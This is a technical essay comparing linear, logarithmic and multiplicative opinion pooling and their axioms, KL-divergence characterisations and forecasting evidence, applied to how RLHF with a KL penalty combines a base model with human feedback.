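# Linear and logarithmic opinion pooling for combining a base model with human feedback

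## Two ways to combine probability distributions

Opinion pooling merges several probability distributions over the same outcomes into one. *Opinion Pooling*, a 2024 survey by Elkin and Pettigrew, introduces the problem with three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. A policymaker who wants a single figure from them needs a rule. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities, which is 50% with equal weights. Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to a power that serves as its weight, multiplies the results for each outcome, and rescales the products so that they sum to one. With equal weights, it gives about 49%. The choice of rule matters much more when somebody is nearly certain. If the most pessimistic epidemiologist put the chance at 0.1% instead of 20%, the linear pool would fall to 43% and the logarithmic pool to 13%.

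Finetuning a language model poses a similar problem. A developer starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text how likely any response is, then adjusts it using human judgements about which responses are better. The finished model has to reflect both sources. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), an analysis of one finetuning algorithm, treats this step as aggregating preferences and compares the outcome with logarithmic pooling. The comparison matters in practice when the two sources disagree sharply about a response, such as a harmful answer that is common in the training text but that human judges reject.

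### From human comparisons to a distribution

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Pretraining adjusts the model to make the text in its training data as probable as possible. The base model, p, is the model before the finetuning step in question, and p(y) is the probability of response y to a given prompt. Papers on reinforcement learning call p the reference policy. Finetuning turns p into the tuned model, π.

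Human feedback often arrives as comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward, r, which is a function (usually another neural network) that maps each response to a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices. Under it, the annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

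exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))].

The probability that an option wins a comparison depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give each option a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a lead of 4 gives it a 98% chance. Fitting r means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

The same formula has a second reading, which psychologists know as the Luce choice rule. Suppose the annotator's preferences amount to a probability distribution h over responses, and the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability h(y₁) / [h(y₁) + h(y₂)]. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with h(y) in the place of exp(r(y)). Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, proved that the standard training loss for rewards recovers this distribution.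 If annotators follow the Luce rule and every pair of responses has some chance of coming up for comparison, the loss is at its minimum when exp(r(y)) is proportional to h(y). A reward therefore converts into a distribution by exponentiating and normalising:

h(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

where the sum runs over all responses y′. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing in h, which is convenient, since comparisons cannot reveal such a constant anyway. Dumoulin and colleagues also ran a simulation. They took a known distribution with two peaks, drew 32,768 pairs of points, generated a choice for each pair by the Luce rule and trained a small network on the choices alone. The exponentiated reward closely matched the original distribution.

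The human-feedback distribution h is only as good as the assumption about how people choose. Dumoulin and colleagues found that a wrong assumption can produce a badly tuned model, and they saw a particular difficulty in data from annotators with diverse viewpoints. In that case, the fitted h describes a single imaginary annotator who may not resemble anyone in the group.

Pooling p and h also requires treating them as two experts' opinions on the same responses. The epidemiologists disagree about a fact, but a base model's p(y) reflects how readily a kind of text occurs, and h(y) reflects how strongly people favour it. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) addresses this difference by treating any distribution over outcomes as a set of preferences, with log p(y) as the utility of outcome y. Exponentiating and normalising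 this utility (the operation called softmax) returns p, just as it turns r into h. This makes the arithmetic of pooling meaningful, but not every argument for a particular pooling rule carries over. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) distinguishes between requiring a pool to represent its members fairly and requiring it to track the truth and reflect the evidence. Arguments based on the second requirement need care in finetuning, because no later event will settle which response was the true one, whereas the question about polio will be settled in 2030.

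### The two rules and an example

Let p₁, …, pₙ be distributions over the same responses, and let w₁, …, wₙ be weights, that is, non-negative numbers that sum to one. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean:

m(y) = w₁p₁(y) + … + wₙpₙ(y).

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean, divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one:

g(y) = p₁(y)^(w₁) × … × pₙ(y)^(wₙ) / Z.

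The linear pool needs no normalizing constant, because an average of distributions is a distribution. The logarithmic pool, which philosophers often call geometric, gets its usual name because it averages logarithms, so that log g(y) is the weighted mean of the log pᵢ(y), minus log Z. In finetuning, the logarithmic pool of p and h therefore adds a multiple of the reward to a multiple of the base model's log-probability and then applies the softmax.

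In this example, a prompt has only three possible responses: a useful answer, a refusal and a harmful answer. The base model gives them probabilities p = (0.60, 0.10, 0.30), in that order, and the distribution from human feedback is h = (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). Under h, annotators are almost evenly split between the useful answer and the refusal, and they prefer either one to the harmful answer about 98% of the time. If the harmful answer has a reward of 0, the useful answer has a reward of 3.91 and the refusal 3.89.

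With equal weights, the linear pool is the average of the two columns. For the logarithmic pool, we multiply the two probabilities of each response and take the square root, which gives 0.548, 0.221 and 0.055. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 0.824, gives the pooled probabilities.

| Response | Base model p | Feedback h | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
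| Useful answer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.665 | 0.852 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.295 | 0.269 | 0.139 |
| Harmful answer | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.155 | 0.066 | 0.009 |

The harmful answer is more than twice as likely under the linear pool as under the logarithmic one. Lee and colleagues describe a way of sampling from the linear pool that explains why. It picks one source at random according to the weights, then draws a response from that source alone. Half the time that source is the base model, which the feedback does not affect and which gives the harmful answer 30% of the time, so stronger human disapproval cannot help much. If h put the harmful answer at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, with the difference going to the refusal, the linear pool would still have it at 0.150, while the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.007. With the original h, the linear pool's weight on the feedback would have to rise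 from 50% to about 81% to match the logarithmic pool's 0.066.

The useful answer is twice as likely as the harmful one under p and 50 times as likely under h. Under the logarithmic pool it is 10 times as likely, which is the geometric mean of those two ratios. Under the linear pool it is about 3.5 times as likely.

If any member with positive weight assigns a response probability zero, the logarithmic pool does too. Lee and colleagues call this a veto. The pool is undefined if every response has probability zero under at least one such member, so Dietrich and List apply the rule only to distributions without zeros. The softmax at the end of a language model produces no exact zeros, so a language model can greatly reduce a response's probability in the pool but cannot make it zero.

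The veto works in both directions, so multiplication penalises a good response that the base model rarely produces just as it penalises a harmful one. In the example, the refusal has almost half of the probability under h but only 0.10 under p, so its probability is slightly lower in the logarithmic pool (0.269) than in the linear pool (0.295). The useful answer has a probability of 0.665 in the logarithmic pool, which is higher than in either source and so could never result from averaging. The two sources overlap most on the useful answer, so normalisation gives it much of the probability that the other two responses lose.

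The last column of the table shows the multiplicative pool, which is closely related to the logarithmic pool but multiplies the distributions at full weight, without taking a root, and then normalises. Balsubramani (2026), in *Information from coincidences*, interprets p(y) × h(y) as the probability that two independent draws, one from each source, both land on y. In this example, about 35% of such pairs would match, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the matches would be harmful answers. According to Dietrich and List, whether to multiply opinions or average them depends on where the opinions come from. If two experts have studied the same evidence and both arrive at 90%, there is no reason to go beyond 90%, and the logarithmic pool stays there. If each started from an even chance and reached 90% from separate private evidence, the combined evidence is stronger, and the multiplicative pool rises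 to almost 99%.

### What each pool minimises

Both pools are also solutions to an optimisation problem, and this is what ties them to the training of neural networks. The connection runs through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(a‖b) = Σ a(y) log[a(y)/b(y)],

with the sum over all responses y. It is zero when a and b are identical and positive otherwise. The order of the two distributions makes a difference, because the average runs over the first of them. In the example, with natural logarithms, KL(p‖h) is 0.97 and KL(h‖p) is 0.65. The harmful answer alone contributes 1.02 to the first figure, since the base model produces it often and h has it 30 times lower. It contributes almost nothing to the second, because samples from h hardly ever contain it.

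For a tuned model π, papers usually call KL(p‖π) the forward KL and KL(π‖p) the reverse KL, but usage varies. Lee and colleagues, for instance, use "forward" for the divergence with the pooled distribution as the first argument, so it is safer to go by the formula than the name.

Now let q be any candidate for the pooled distribution, and score it by the weighted sum of its divergences from the members. Suppose first that the members stand in first place. Splitting log(pᵢ/q) into log(pᵢ/m) + log(m/q), where m is the linear pool, gives

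Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖q) = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖m) + KL(m‖q).

The first term on the right does not contain q. The second is zero only if q = m, so the linear pool is the best candidate.

Suppose instead that q stands in first place. The weighted sum of the log pᵢ(y) is the logarithm of the product in the definition of the logarithmic pool, which equals log g(y) + log Z. Substituting this gives

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(q‖pᵢ) = KL(q‖g) − log Z.

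This score is smallest at q = g, the logarithmic pool. Its minimum value is −log Z, which Balsubramani uses to measure how much the members disagree. For the three responses, the logarithmic pool scores 0.194 and the linear pool 0.248. On the score that takes the members as the first argument, the linear pool is lower, at 0.158 compared with 0.212 for the logarithmic pool.

The linear pool is the distribution q that minimises the weighted sum of KL(pᵢ‖q). This divergence is infinite if q excludes a response that pᵢ allows, so the linear pool must include every response that any member allows. The logarithmic pool minimises the weighted sum of KL(q‖pᵢ), which is infinite if q allows a response that any pᵢ excludes, so it can include only responses that all members allow.

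Training losses contain the same two expressions. When a model q is trained to predict text from a source pᵢ, the loss is the average of −log q(y) over that text. This equals KL(pᵢ‖q) plus the entropy of pᵢ, which training cannot change. A sufficiently flexible model trained on equal shares of text from p and h will therefore approach their linear pool. In reinforcement learning, the loss is computed on responses the model generates, so the averages are taken over q. The penalty for drifting from the base model is then commonly KL(q‖p), with the tuned model q as the first argument, which favors multiplying the distributions.

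### Origins

The linear pool is the older rule. Dietrich and List trace it to a 1961 paper by Stone "or even Laplace", and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) still describes it as the prevalent way to merge probabilistic forecasts. Much of the theory of both pools dates from the 1980s. Genest's 1983 dissertation, *Towards a consensus of opinion*, derived each pool from sets of axioms. It also found that the linear pool has the greatest expected information content under Kullback and Leibler's definition of information. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* later showed that each pool is optimal under one direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

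In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, Genest showed that, under certain regularity conditions, a group must use the logarithmic pool if it wants the same result whether its members update on shared data before or after pooling. Genest and Zidek (1986) critically reviewed the results of these years in *Combining Probability Distributions*, which includes an annotated bibliography.

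Machine learning researchers came to multiplication separately. In 2002 Geoffrey Hinton published a training method for the "product of experts", a model that multiplies the distributions of several component models and renormalises the result. Balsubramani connects it with logarithmic pooling, as do Lee and colleagues, although a product in which each distribution has a weight of one is strictly a multiplicative pool. Lee and colleagues add that the architecture of language models supports this operation directly. The last layer outputs a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities, so adding the logits of two models multiplies their distributions.

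## What each rule preserves and what it breaks

Statisticians and philosophers usually compare pooling rules by checking which ones do what a good rule should, such as preserving an opinion that everybody already shares. Elkin and Pettigrew call their own requirements more of a wish list than a coherent set, because a group can rarely have all of them at once. The table shows how the three pools fare on seven requirements, leaving aside the trivial pool that copies one member's opinion.

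| Property | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity preservation | yes | yes | no |
| Consensus preservation | yes | yes | yes |
| Veto | no | yes | yes |
| Marginalisation | yes | no | no |
| Independence preservation | no | no | no |
| External Bayesianity | no | yes | no |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | no | no | yes |

### Unanimity, consensus and the veto

A rule preserves unanimity if it returns p whenever every member's distribution is p. The linear pool does, because w₁p + … + wₙp = p when the weights sum to one. The logarithmic pool does too, because the exponents in p^(w₁) × … × p^(wₙ) sum to one. The multiplicative pool does not preserve unanimity. For example, multiplying two copies of the base model from the earlier example, with probabilities (0.60, 0.10, 0.30), gives (0.78, 0.02, 0.20) after normalization. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (Razo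 and Cohen, 2026) shows that with two equally weighted members only the exponent ½ works. With exponent λ, the pool of p with itself is proportional to p^(2λ), so an outcome that is s times as likely as another under p is s^(2λ) times as likely in the pool. For s other than 1, the two ratios are equal only when 2λ = 1.

An event is a set of outcomes, such as "the response is harmful". A rule preserves consensus if the pool gives an event probability zero whenever every member does, and likewise for probability one. All three rules do this, because averaging or multiplying zeros gives zero. When the members are not certain, only the linear pool always keeps an event's probability between their lowest and highest. Suppose one member gives three responses probabilities of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.000001, and another gives them the same probabilities in reverse order. Both give the middle response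 a 2% chance, but the equal-weight logarithmic pool gives it 91%, because each member gives almost no probability to the other's most probable response.

Opinions differ on whether this veto is desirable. Lee and colleagues count its absence against the linear pool, which can let through an outcome that one member finds intolerable. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, list the veto among the known limitations of the logarithmic pool, because a single expert with too narrow an opinion can exclude the truth. If that expert is certain of one value, so is the pool, whatever the weights. Language models never give exact zeros, so with them the weights determine how strong the veto is. A member that cuts a response's probability by a factor of a million cuts its unnormalised score in the pool by a factor of 1,000 if the member's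 weight is a half, but only by a factor of about 4 if it is a tenth.

### Merging and splitting responses

People often care more about the kind of response than its exact wording. A rule has the marginalisation property if pooling the detailed distributions and then summing the probabilities within each kind gives the same result as summing first and then pooling. The linear pool has this property because a weighted average of sums equals the sum of the weighted averages.

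The logarithmic pool does not preserve marginalisation. In the earlier example, the base model gave the useful answer 0.60 and the feedback distribution gave it 0.50. Suppose that answer is split into two phrasings. The base model gives them 0.59 and 0.01, and the feedback distribution gives them 0.01 and 0.49, so the totals are unchanged. The square root of the product of the two sources' probabilities was 0.548 for the single answer, but is only 0.077 and 0.070 for the two phrasings. The useful answer therefore falls from 66% of the pool to 35%. The harmful answer rises from 6.6% to 13%, although its probability is unchanged in both sources. Under the linear pool it stays at 15.5%. Some recent papers say that the logarithmic pool preserves marginalisation too, which this example refutes. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) correctly states that the linear pool preserves it and the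 logarithmic pool does not.

McConway proved in 1981 that marginalisation amounts to eventwise independence, meaning that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that same event. Dietrich and List credit Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway with the theorem that follows: with at least three outcomes, the linear pools are the only rules that have this property and preserve unanimity. The argument is short. Let D_A be the function that turns the members' probabilities for event A into the pooled one. By unanimity, it returns zero when every member gives A zero. If A and B exclude each other, the pooled probability of "A or B" must equal the sum of the pooled probabilities of A and of B. Setting every member's probability for B to zero shows that "A or B" has the same function as A, and setting those for A to zero shows that it has the same function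 as B. So one function D serves for all events, and D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). The only functions of this kind with values between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, and unanimity makes the weights add up to one. (With only two outcomes, "A or B" is always certain and the argument does not get started.)

One practical advantage of eventwise independence is that nobody can change the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. But Dietrich and List doubt that it makes sense for every event. The pooled probability of "snow or wind", for example, should arguably depend on what the members think about snow and about wind separately.

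The logarithmic pool instead preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes. The pooled odds of response a against response b depend only on the members' own odds of a against b, and rise when those rise. Carvalho and colleagues call a version of this property relative propensity consistency. In the phrasing example, the refusal is about four times as likely as the harmful answer both before and after the split. This property suits human comparisons well, because they reveal these ratios. The linear pool requires h(y) itself, which can only be computed by summing over all possible responses.

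No pool in the table preserves independence in general. Suppose two sources both treat length and tone as unrelated, but one makes 90% of responses long and 90% formal, while the other makes 10% long and 10% formal. Their equal-weight linear pool makes half the responses long and half formal, but 41% are both, where unrelated features would give 25%. The features become correlated because both depend on which source the response came from. The logarithmic pool gives 25% here, because a product of distributions that factor into length and tone also factors. It can fail when responses differ in other ways too. Suppose both sources give each of the four combinations of length and tone 25%, and disagree only about how to phrase long formal responses, which one source splits 24 to 1 between two phrasings and the other splits 1 to 24. The logarithmic pool then makes 41% of responses long and 41%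 formal, but 12% are both, where unrelated features would give 17%.

Genest and Wagner proved in 1987 that the failure to preserve independence extends to a much wider class of rules. Dietrich and List are not very troubled by this. They point out that some independence is accidental, and that only the kind that reflects causal structure seems worth preserving.

### Shared evidence and external Bayesianity

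Suppose two epidemiologists put the chance of polio being gone by 2030 at 90% and 10%. A new survey then finds a result that had an 80% chance if polio will be gone by then and a 20% chance if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by four, from 9:1 to 36:1 (97%) and from 1:9 to 4:9 (31%). The linear pool of their new opinions is 64%. But if they had pooled first, they would have started at 50%, and the survey would have moved them to 80%.

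External Bayesianity rules out this kind of discrepancy. Madansky introduced it in a 1964 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *Externally Bayesian Groups*, as the requirement that a group's decisions look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. In the notation used here, let L(y) be the likelihood of the evidence if y is the true outcome. Updating on it multiplies each pᵢ(y) by L(y) and renormalises. If the members update first, their logarithmic pool is proportional to

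(p₁L)^(w₁) × … × (pₙL)^(wₙ) = p₁^(w₁) × … × pₙ^(wₙ) × L^(w₁ + … + wₙ).

If the members pool first and update afterwards, the same product contains L to the power of one. The two results agree for every possible L only if the weights sum to one. In the survey example, the equal-weight logarithmic pool gives 80% either way, since the geometric mean of 36 and 4/9 is 4. The multiplicative pool also starts at 50%, but reaches 94% if the members update first, because it counts the survey once per member. Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally produces weights that sum to more than one, so its result can also depend on the order of pooling and updating.

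A violation lets whoever controls the timing influence the result. With the linear pool, releasing the survey before the epidemiologists combine their views gives a lower figure than releasing it afterwards. In finetuning, L can also represent a filter that scales down certain responses by fixed factors. With a logarithmic pool, a developer gets the same distribution whether they filter both sources before pooling or filter the pooled result.

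Logarithmic pooling with fixed weights is the unique externally Bayesian rule only under regularity conditions, which Carvalho and colleagues omit when they repeat Genest's uniqueness result. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described the whole class, which also includes pools whose weights depend on the members' opinions. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) adds unanimity, equal treatment of members, continuity and a further technical condition, but the weights can still vary with the opinions. Dietrich and List regard the extra axioms that would make the weights fixed as technical and not compelling in themselves.

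Even these flexible weights must stay fixed when shared evidence arrives. One objection is that the group should trust the optimistic epidemiologist more after the survey, because the optimist would have given its result a 74% chance beforehand and the pessimist only 26%. The linear pool does give the optimist more weight if the group updates the pooled opinion. The weights start equal, but the resulting 80% is the average of the two new opinions with weights of 74% and 26%.

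The logarithmic pool also reaches 80%, with equal weights. Both epidemiologists accept that the survey favours eradication by four to one, which multiplies the pooled odds by four. Changing the weights to 74% and 26% as well would count the survey twice and raise the pooled probability to 92%. Evidence has to change the weights in a linear pool because they behave like probabilities that a given member is right, whereas the weights in a logarithmic pool only measure influence.

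I find this convincing only as far as the members agree about L. If they read the survey differently, or if one of them has done better on quite different questions, external Bayesianity no longer applies and there may be good reason to change the weights. Carvalho and colleagues do this by placing a probability distribution over the weights and updating it on data. This works in their applications, but the weights are hard to identify for some combinations of opinions and data. A pool that learns its weights this way also loses the guarantee that fixed weights provide.

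### Private evidence and the multiplicative pool

External Bayesianity makes sense when every member receives the same evidence, but often only one member receives it. Dietrich and List therefore propose individualwise Bayesianity, which requires that updating one member on private evidence before pooling give the same result as pooling first and then updating the group on that evidence. The multiplicative pool satisfies this condition because p₁ × (p₂L) = (p₁ × p₂) × L. The logarithmic pool does not, because it raises L to the power of that member's weight. With two equally weighted members, evidence that should multiply the odds by 16 multiplies them by 4.

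They also proved that only multiplicative pools satisfy the axiom. In the proof, every member starts with the uniform distribution, and p₀ is the pool of these distributions. If the first member updates on evidence with likelihood p₁, that member then holds p₁, and by the axiom the pool is multiplied by p₁. Repeating this for each member gives p₀ × p₁ × … × pₙ, normalised.

The extra factor p₀ corrects for the prior the members shared. If they all began with the same prior q and have learned nothing since, the pool should be q, so p₀ must be proportional to 1/q^(n−1). For two members, that means dividing by the prior once. Leaving out the correction can cause a large error when the prior is far from even. For example, if a disease affects 10% of patients and two doctors' independent tests have each raised the probability from 10% to 50%, multiplying their opinions gives 50%. Dividing out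 the duplicate prior gives 90%, which is what Bayes' rule gives for both tests together.

Razo and Cohen point out that the multiplicative pool (exponent 1) and the logarithmic pool (exponent ½) rank individual responses in the same order but can rank classes of responses differently. Raising products to a positive power preserves their order, but not necessarily the order of their sums. In their example, four responses have products of 0.9, 0.01, 0.3 and 0.3. In the multiplicative pool, the first two have a larger total than the other two, 0.91 to 0.60. In the logarithmic pool, which takes square roots, the first two have a smaller total, 1.05 to 1.10.

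### Matching the rule to the evidence

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, construct situations in which the right answer follows from probability theory and check which formula gives it, instead of starting from axioms as is usual.

The linear pool is exact when one member is right and nobody knows which. For example, suppose a question about "Cambridge" is ambiguous, and a claim has a 30% chance of being true if the question means the English city and an 80% chance if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true, which is the plain average. Dietrich and List hold that linear pooling has a procedural justification, as a fair representation of the members, but no epistemic one. The Cambridge example qualifies their view, because the two figures are answers to different questions and only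 one of them applies. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) also derives the linear pool from Bayes' theorem, for a decision maker who has specified only the average of the probabilities they expect to hear and who requires a certain kind of consistency from the formula.

As in the earlier example of two experts at 90%, the logarithmic pool is exact when the members have the same evidence, and the multiplicative pool is exact when they start from an even chance and have independent evidence. The evidence must be independent both among cases where the claim is true and among cases where it is false.

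Tammet and colleagues also find that the logarithmic pool is exact when the evidence is independent but each member exaggerates by doubling their log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Halving each member's log-odds undoes the exaggeration, and adding the results combines the independent evidence.

When members share an error, multiplying their opinions is dangerous. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, state the problem as a theorem about estimates of a number. Suppose K sources each report a normal distribution with variance S, centred on the truth plus a common bias b plus independent noise. Multiplying the K distributions gives a normal distribution with variance S/K. Its centre approaches the truth plus b. As K grows the pool becomes ever more certain of the wrong value, and the chance that its credible interval contains the truth falls to zero. If the bias equals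 one standard deviation of a single report, 25 sources produce a pool whose centre is typically about five of its own standard deviations from the truth. (Zou and Liu call this a logarithmic pool with unit weights. With weights of 1/K, the variance would stay at S.)

They also measured how much error language models share by asking two models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, to estimate the effect of each variable in several statistical problems. The errors had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated draws, rewordings of the prompt and the two vendors, and the average of 20 draws was no more accurate than one draw. This is roughly what one would expect, since at a correlation of 0.95, averaging 20 equally noisy estimates removes only about 5% of the error variance. Statisticians have long known about the general problem of dependent errors. Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions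 from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) built dependence into the pooling model.

The same worry applies to a base model and human feedback. The people who wrote the training text and the people who judged the responses may well share prejudices, and a product will strengthen whatever both sources favour, whether or not it is right.

### Two arguments for geometric pooling

In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg examine how well the logarithmic pool, which they call geometric, recovers evidence that someone else has gathered. They begin with an argument by Baccelli and Stewart, whose *Support for Geometric Pooling* looks for pools that agree with Bayesian updating. Two people with the same prior learn about different tosses of a coin, and each reports a probability for every possible complete sequence. Suppose one has seen heads on the first of two tosses and the other has seen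 tails on the second. The logarithmic pool gives 100% to heads–tails, the only sequence consistent with both observations. With the prior that Pettigrew and Weisberg use, the linear pool gives a third to heads–tails and a third each to heads–heads and tails–tails, even though one person knows the first of these is impossible and the other knows the second is.

Each person's evidence rules out some sequences and leaves the others in their prior proportions. The logarithmic pool gives zero probability to any sequence that either person's evidence has ruled out (the veto property), and the remaining sequences keep their prior proportions.

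Pettigrew and Weisberg object that the harmonic pool, which uses pq/(p + q) in place of √(pq), gives the same result here, as does a rule that uses only the zeros in the other person's opinion. They also object that when the two priors differ, the logarithmic pool mixes the priors as well as the evidence, which may not suit someone who wants only the evidence. They add that a person who can report a probability for every sequence could more easily report the tosses. The argument also depends on exact zeros, so it does not apply directly to language models.

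Suppose two people are estimating a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in another 100. Their combined data, 100 heads in 200 tosses, point clearly to 50%, but the linear pool of their opinions has two separate peaks, near 30% and 70%. The logarithmic pool with an exponent of ½ on each opinion has one peak at 50%, but it is as wide as if there had been only 100 tosses. In general, pooling with an exponent of α on each opinion is equivalent to learning from a fraction α of the combined data, so the pool uses all the evidence when α = 1.

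Full exponents count evidence more than once if the same people pool repeatedly. Suppose one person tosses heads and then tails, the other tosses tails twice, and they pool after each round with α = 1. They end up with the opinion that six tosses with two heads would justify, though there were only four tosses and one head, because the first round is counted twice. With α = ½, the proportion of heads stays correct at one in four.

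This loss of evidence also explains a puzzling result from computer simulations by the philosopher Igor Douven. Groups that pooled geometrically were more accurate when their members overreacted to their own coin tosses than when they followed Bayes' rule. Pettigrew and Weisberg repeated the simulation with 50 members and 500 rounds. Pooling among 50 people reduces each person's evidence to a fiftieth of its strength, and overreacting partly makes up for the loss. They show that the best policy on average is to treat each toss as if it were 50 identical ones and then pool with everybody. With only five members, overreacting no longer helped.

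### What forecasting records show

Real forecasters share some of their evidence but not all of it, and their records show in which direction the standard pools go wrong. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events they call 80% likely, 80% happen, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a linear pool of calibrated forecasters who sometimes disagree is never calibrated. To prove this for two forecasters with equal weights, let f₁ and f₂ be their forecasts, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For any calibrated forecast f, the expected value of Yf equals that of f². If the average of f₁ and f₂ were also calibrated, its expected square would therefore equal the average of the expected squares of f₁ and f₂. This is impossible because the square of an average is less than the average of the squares whenever the two forecasts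 differ, as they sometimes do.

Linear pools usually err by being underconfident. If two forecasters start from an even chance and independent evidence takes each of them to 80%, the event happens 94% of the time, but their linear pool gives 80%. Ranjan and Gneiting corrected for this by passing the average through a fitted curve that can push it towards 0 or 1. The correction can make the forecast worse when all the forecasters are overconfident in the same way, because their average is already too extreme.

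Another remedy, which forecasters call extremising, takes the geometric mean of the odds and pushes it away from 50%. For a yes-or-no question, this mean is the logarithmic pool with equal weights. Extremising multiplies the mean log-odds by a factor γ, so each of n forecasters has a weight of γ/n and the weights sum to γ. The logarithmic pool has γ = 1 and the multiplicative pool has γ = n. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014, by Baron and colleagues and by Satopää and colleagues, in which factors above one improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online review of pooling methods, gives fitted values between 1.161 and 3.921 for an estimator of this type. If the geometric mean of the odds is 4:1, or 80%, the lowest factor raises it to 83% and the highest to 99.6%.

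In a large group, even the highest of these factors is far below n, which is consistent with forecasters sharing most of their evidence but doesn't prove it. Tammet and colleagues show that the right factor also depends on how forecasters report their probabilities. If two forecasters have independent evidence but each exaggerates by multiplying their log-odds by k, the correct factor is 2/k, so a value near one could mean shared evidence or exaggeration.

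Counting right and wrong answers can't distinguish the linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pools when they combine two forecasts with equal weights, because Tammet and colleagues prove that all three results always fall on the same side of 50%. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the pools give 55%, 57% and 63% respectively. The choice of pool matters more for a language model that samples its responses. If it answers a million prompts, a harmful response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will appear about 1,000 times, and one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 about 10 times, even if the most likely response is the same in both cases.

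## Reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of combining a base model with human preferences, and its usual form multiplies the two distributions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes three stages. Developers first train a pretrained model to imitate good responses. They then collect human comparisons of its outputs and fit a reward model r to them. In the last stage, the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The base model p is the model just before this last stage.

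If only the reward counted, the best model would produce nothing but the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward would lead to it. To prevent it, developers subtract a penalty for leaving the base model and train π to maximise

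E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖p),

where the average E runs over responses that π generates.

### The optimum and its implied weights

The KL divergence is also an average over π, so the two terms combine into the average of r(y) − β log[π(y)/p(y)]. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

log π(y) − log[p(y) exp(r(y)/β)].

The product in the second bracket is not yet a distribution, because its values sum to some number Z that need not be one. Dividing by Z gives

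π*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimum.

Since exp(r(y)) is proportional to h(y), the optimum is proportional to p(y) × h(y)^(1/β). *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* describes this as logarithmic pooling of p and h with weights of 1 and 1/β. These weights always sum to more than one, so π* is not a logarithmic pool in the strict sense. It is a strict logarithmic pool raised to a power:

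π* ∝ [p^(β/(1+β)) × h^(1/(1+β))]^((1+β)/β).

The weights inside the bracket sum to one, and the outer exponent sharpens the pool by shifting probability toward the likeliest responses. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, with p = (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) and h = (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) for the useful answer, the refusal and the harmful answer.

| β | Weight on p | Weight on h | Exponent | Pool before sharpening | Optimum π* |
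|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | (0.665, 0.269, 0.066) | (0.852, 0.139, 0.0085) |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3 | (0.624, 0.339, 0.037) | (0.862, 0.138, 0.0002) |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 11 | (0.537, 0.448, 0.014) | (0.880, 0.120, 5 × 10⁻¹⁸) |

At β = 1 the optimum is the multiplicative pool. As β falls, the probability of the harmful answer drops almost to zero, mostly because of the exponent that sharpens the pool. Before sharpening, the pool with 91% of its weight on the feedback still gives the harmful answer a probability of 1.4%, slightly more than h does. The 91% weight alone is also a poor guide to the refusal's final probability, which is only 12% even though annotators like the refusal almost as much as the useful answer. Because the two rewards are nearly equal, the ratio of the useful answer to the refusal stays close to the base model's six to one.

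When β is small, a slight preference among annotators can change the model's odds a lot. If annotators prefer one response to another 60% of the time, the odds of the model giving the preferred response rather than the other are multiplied by 1.5^(1/β), which is 2.25 at β = 0.5 and about 58 at β = 0.1.

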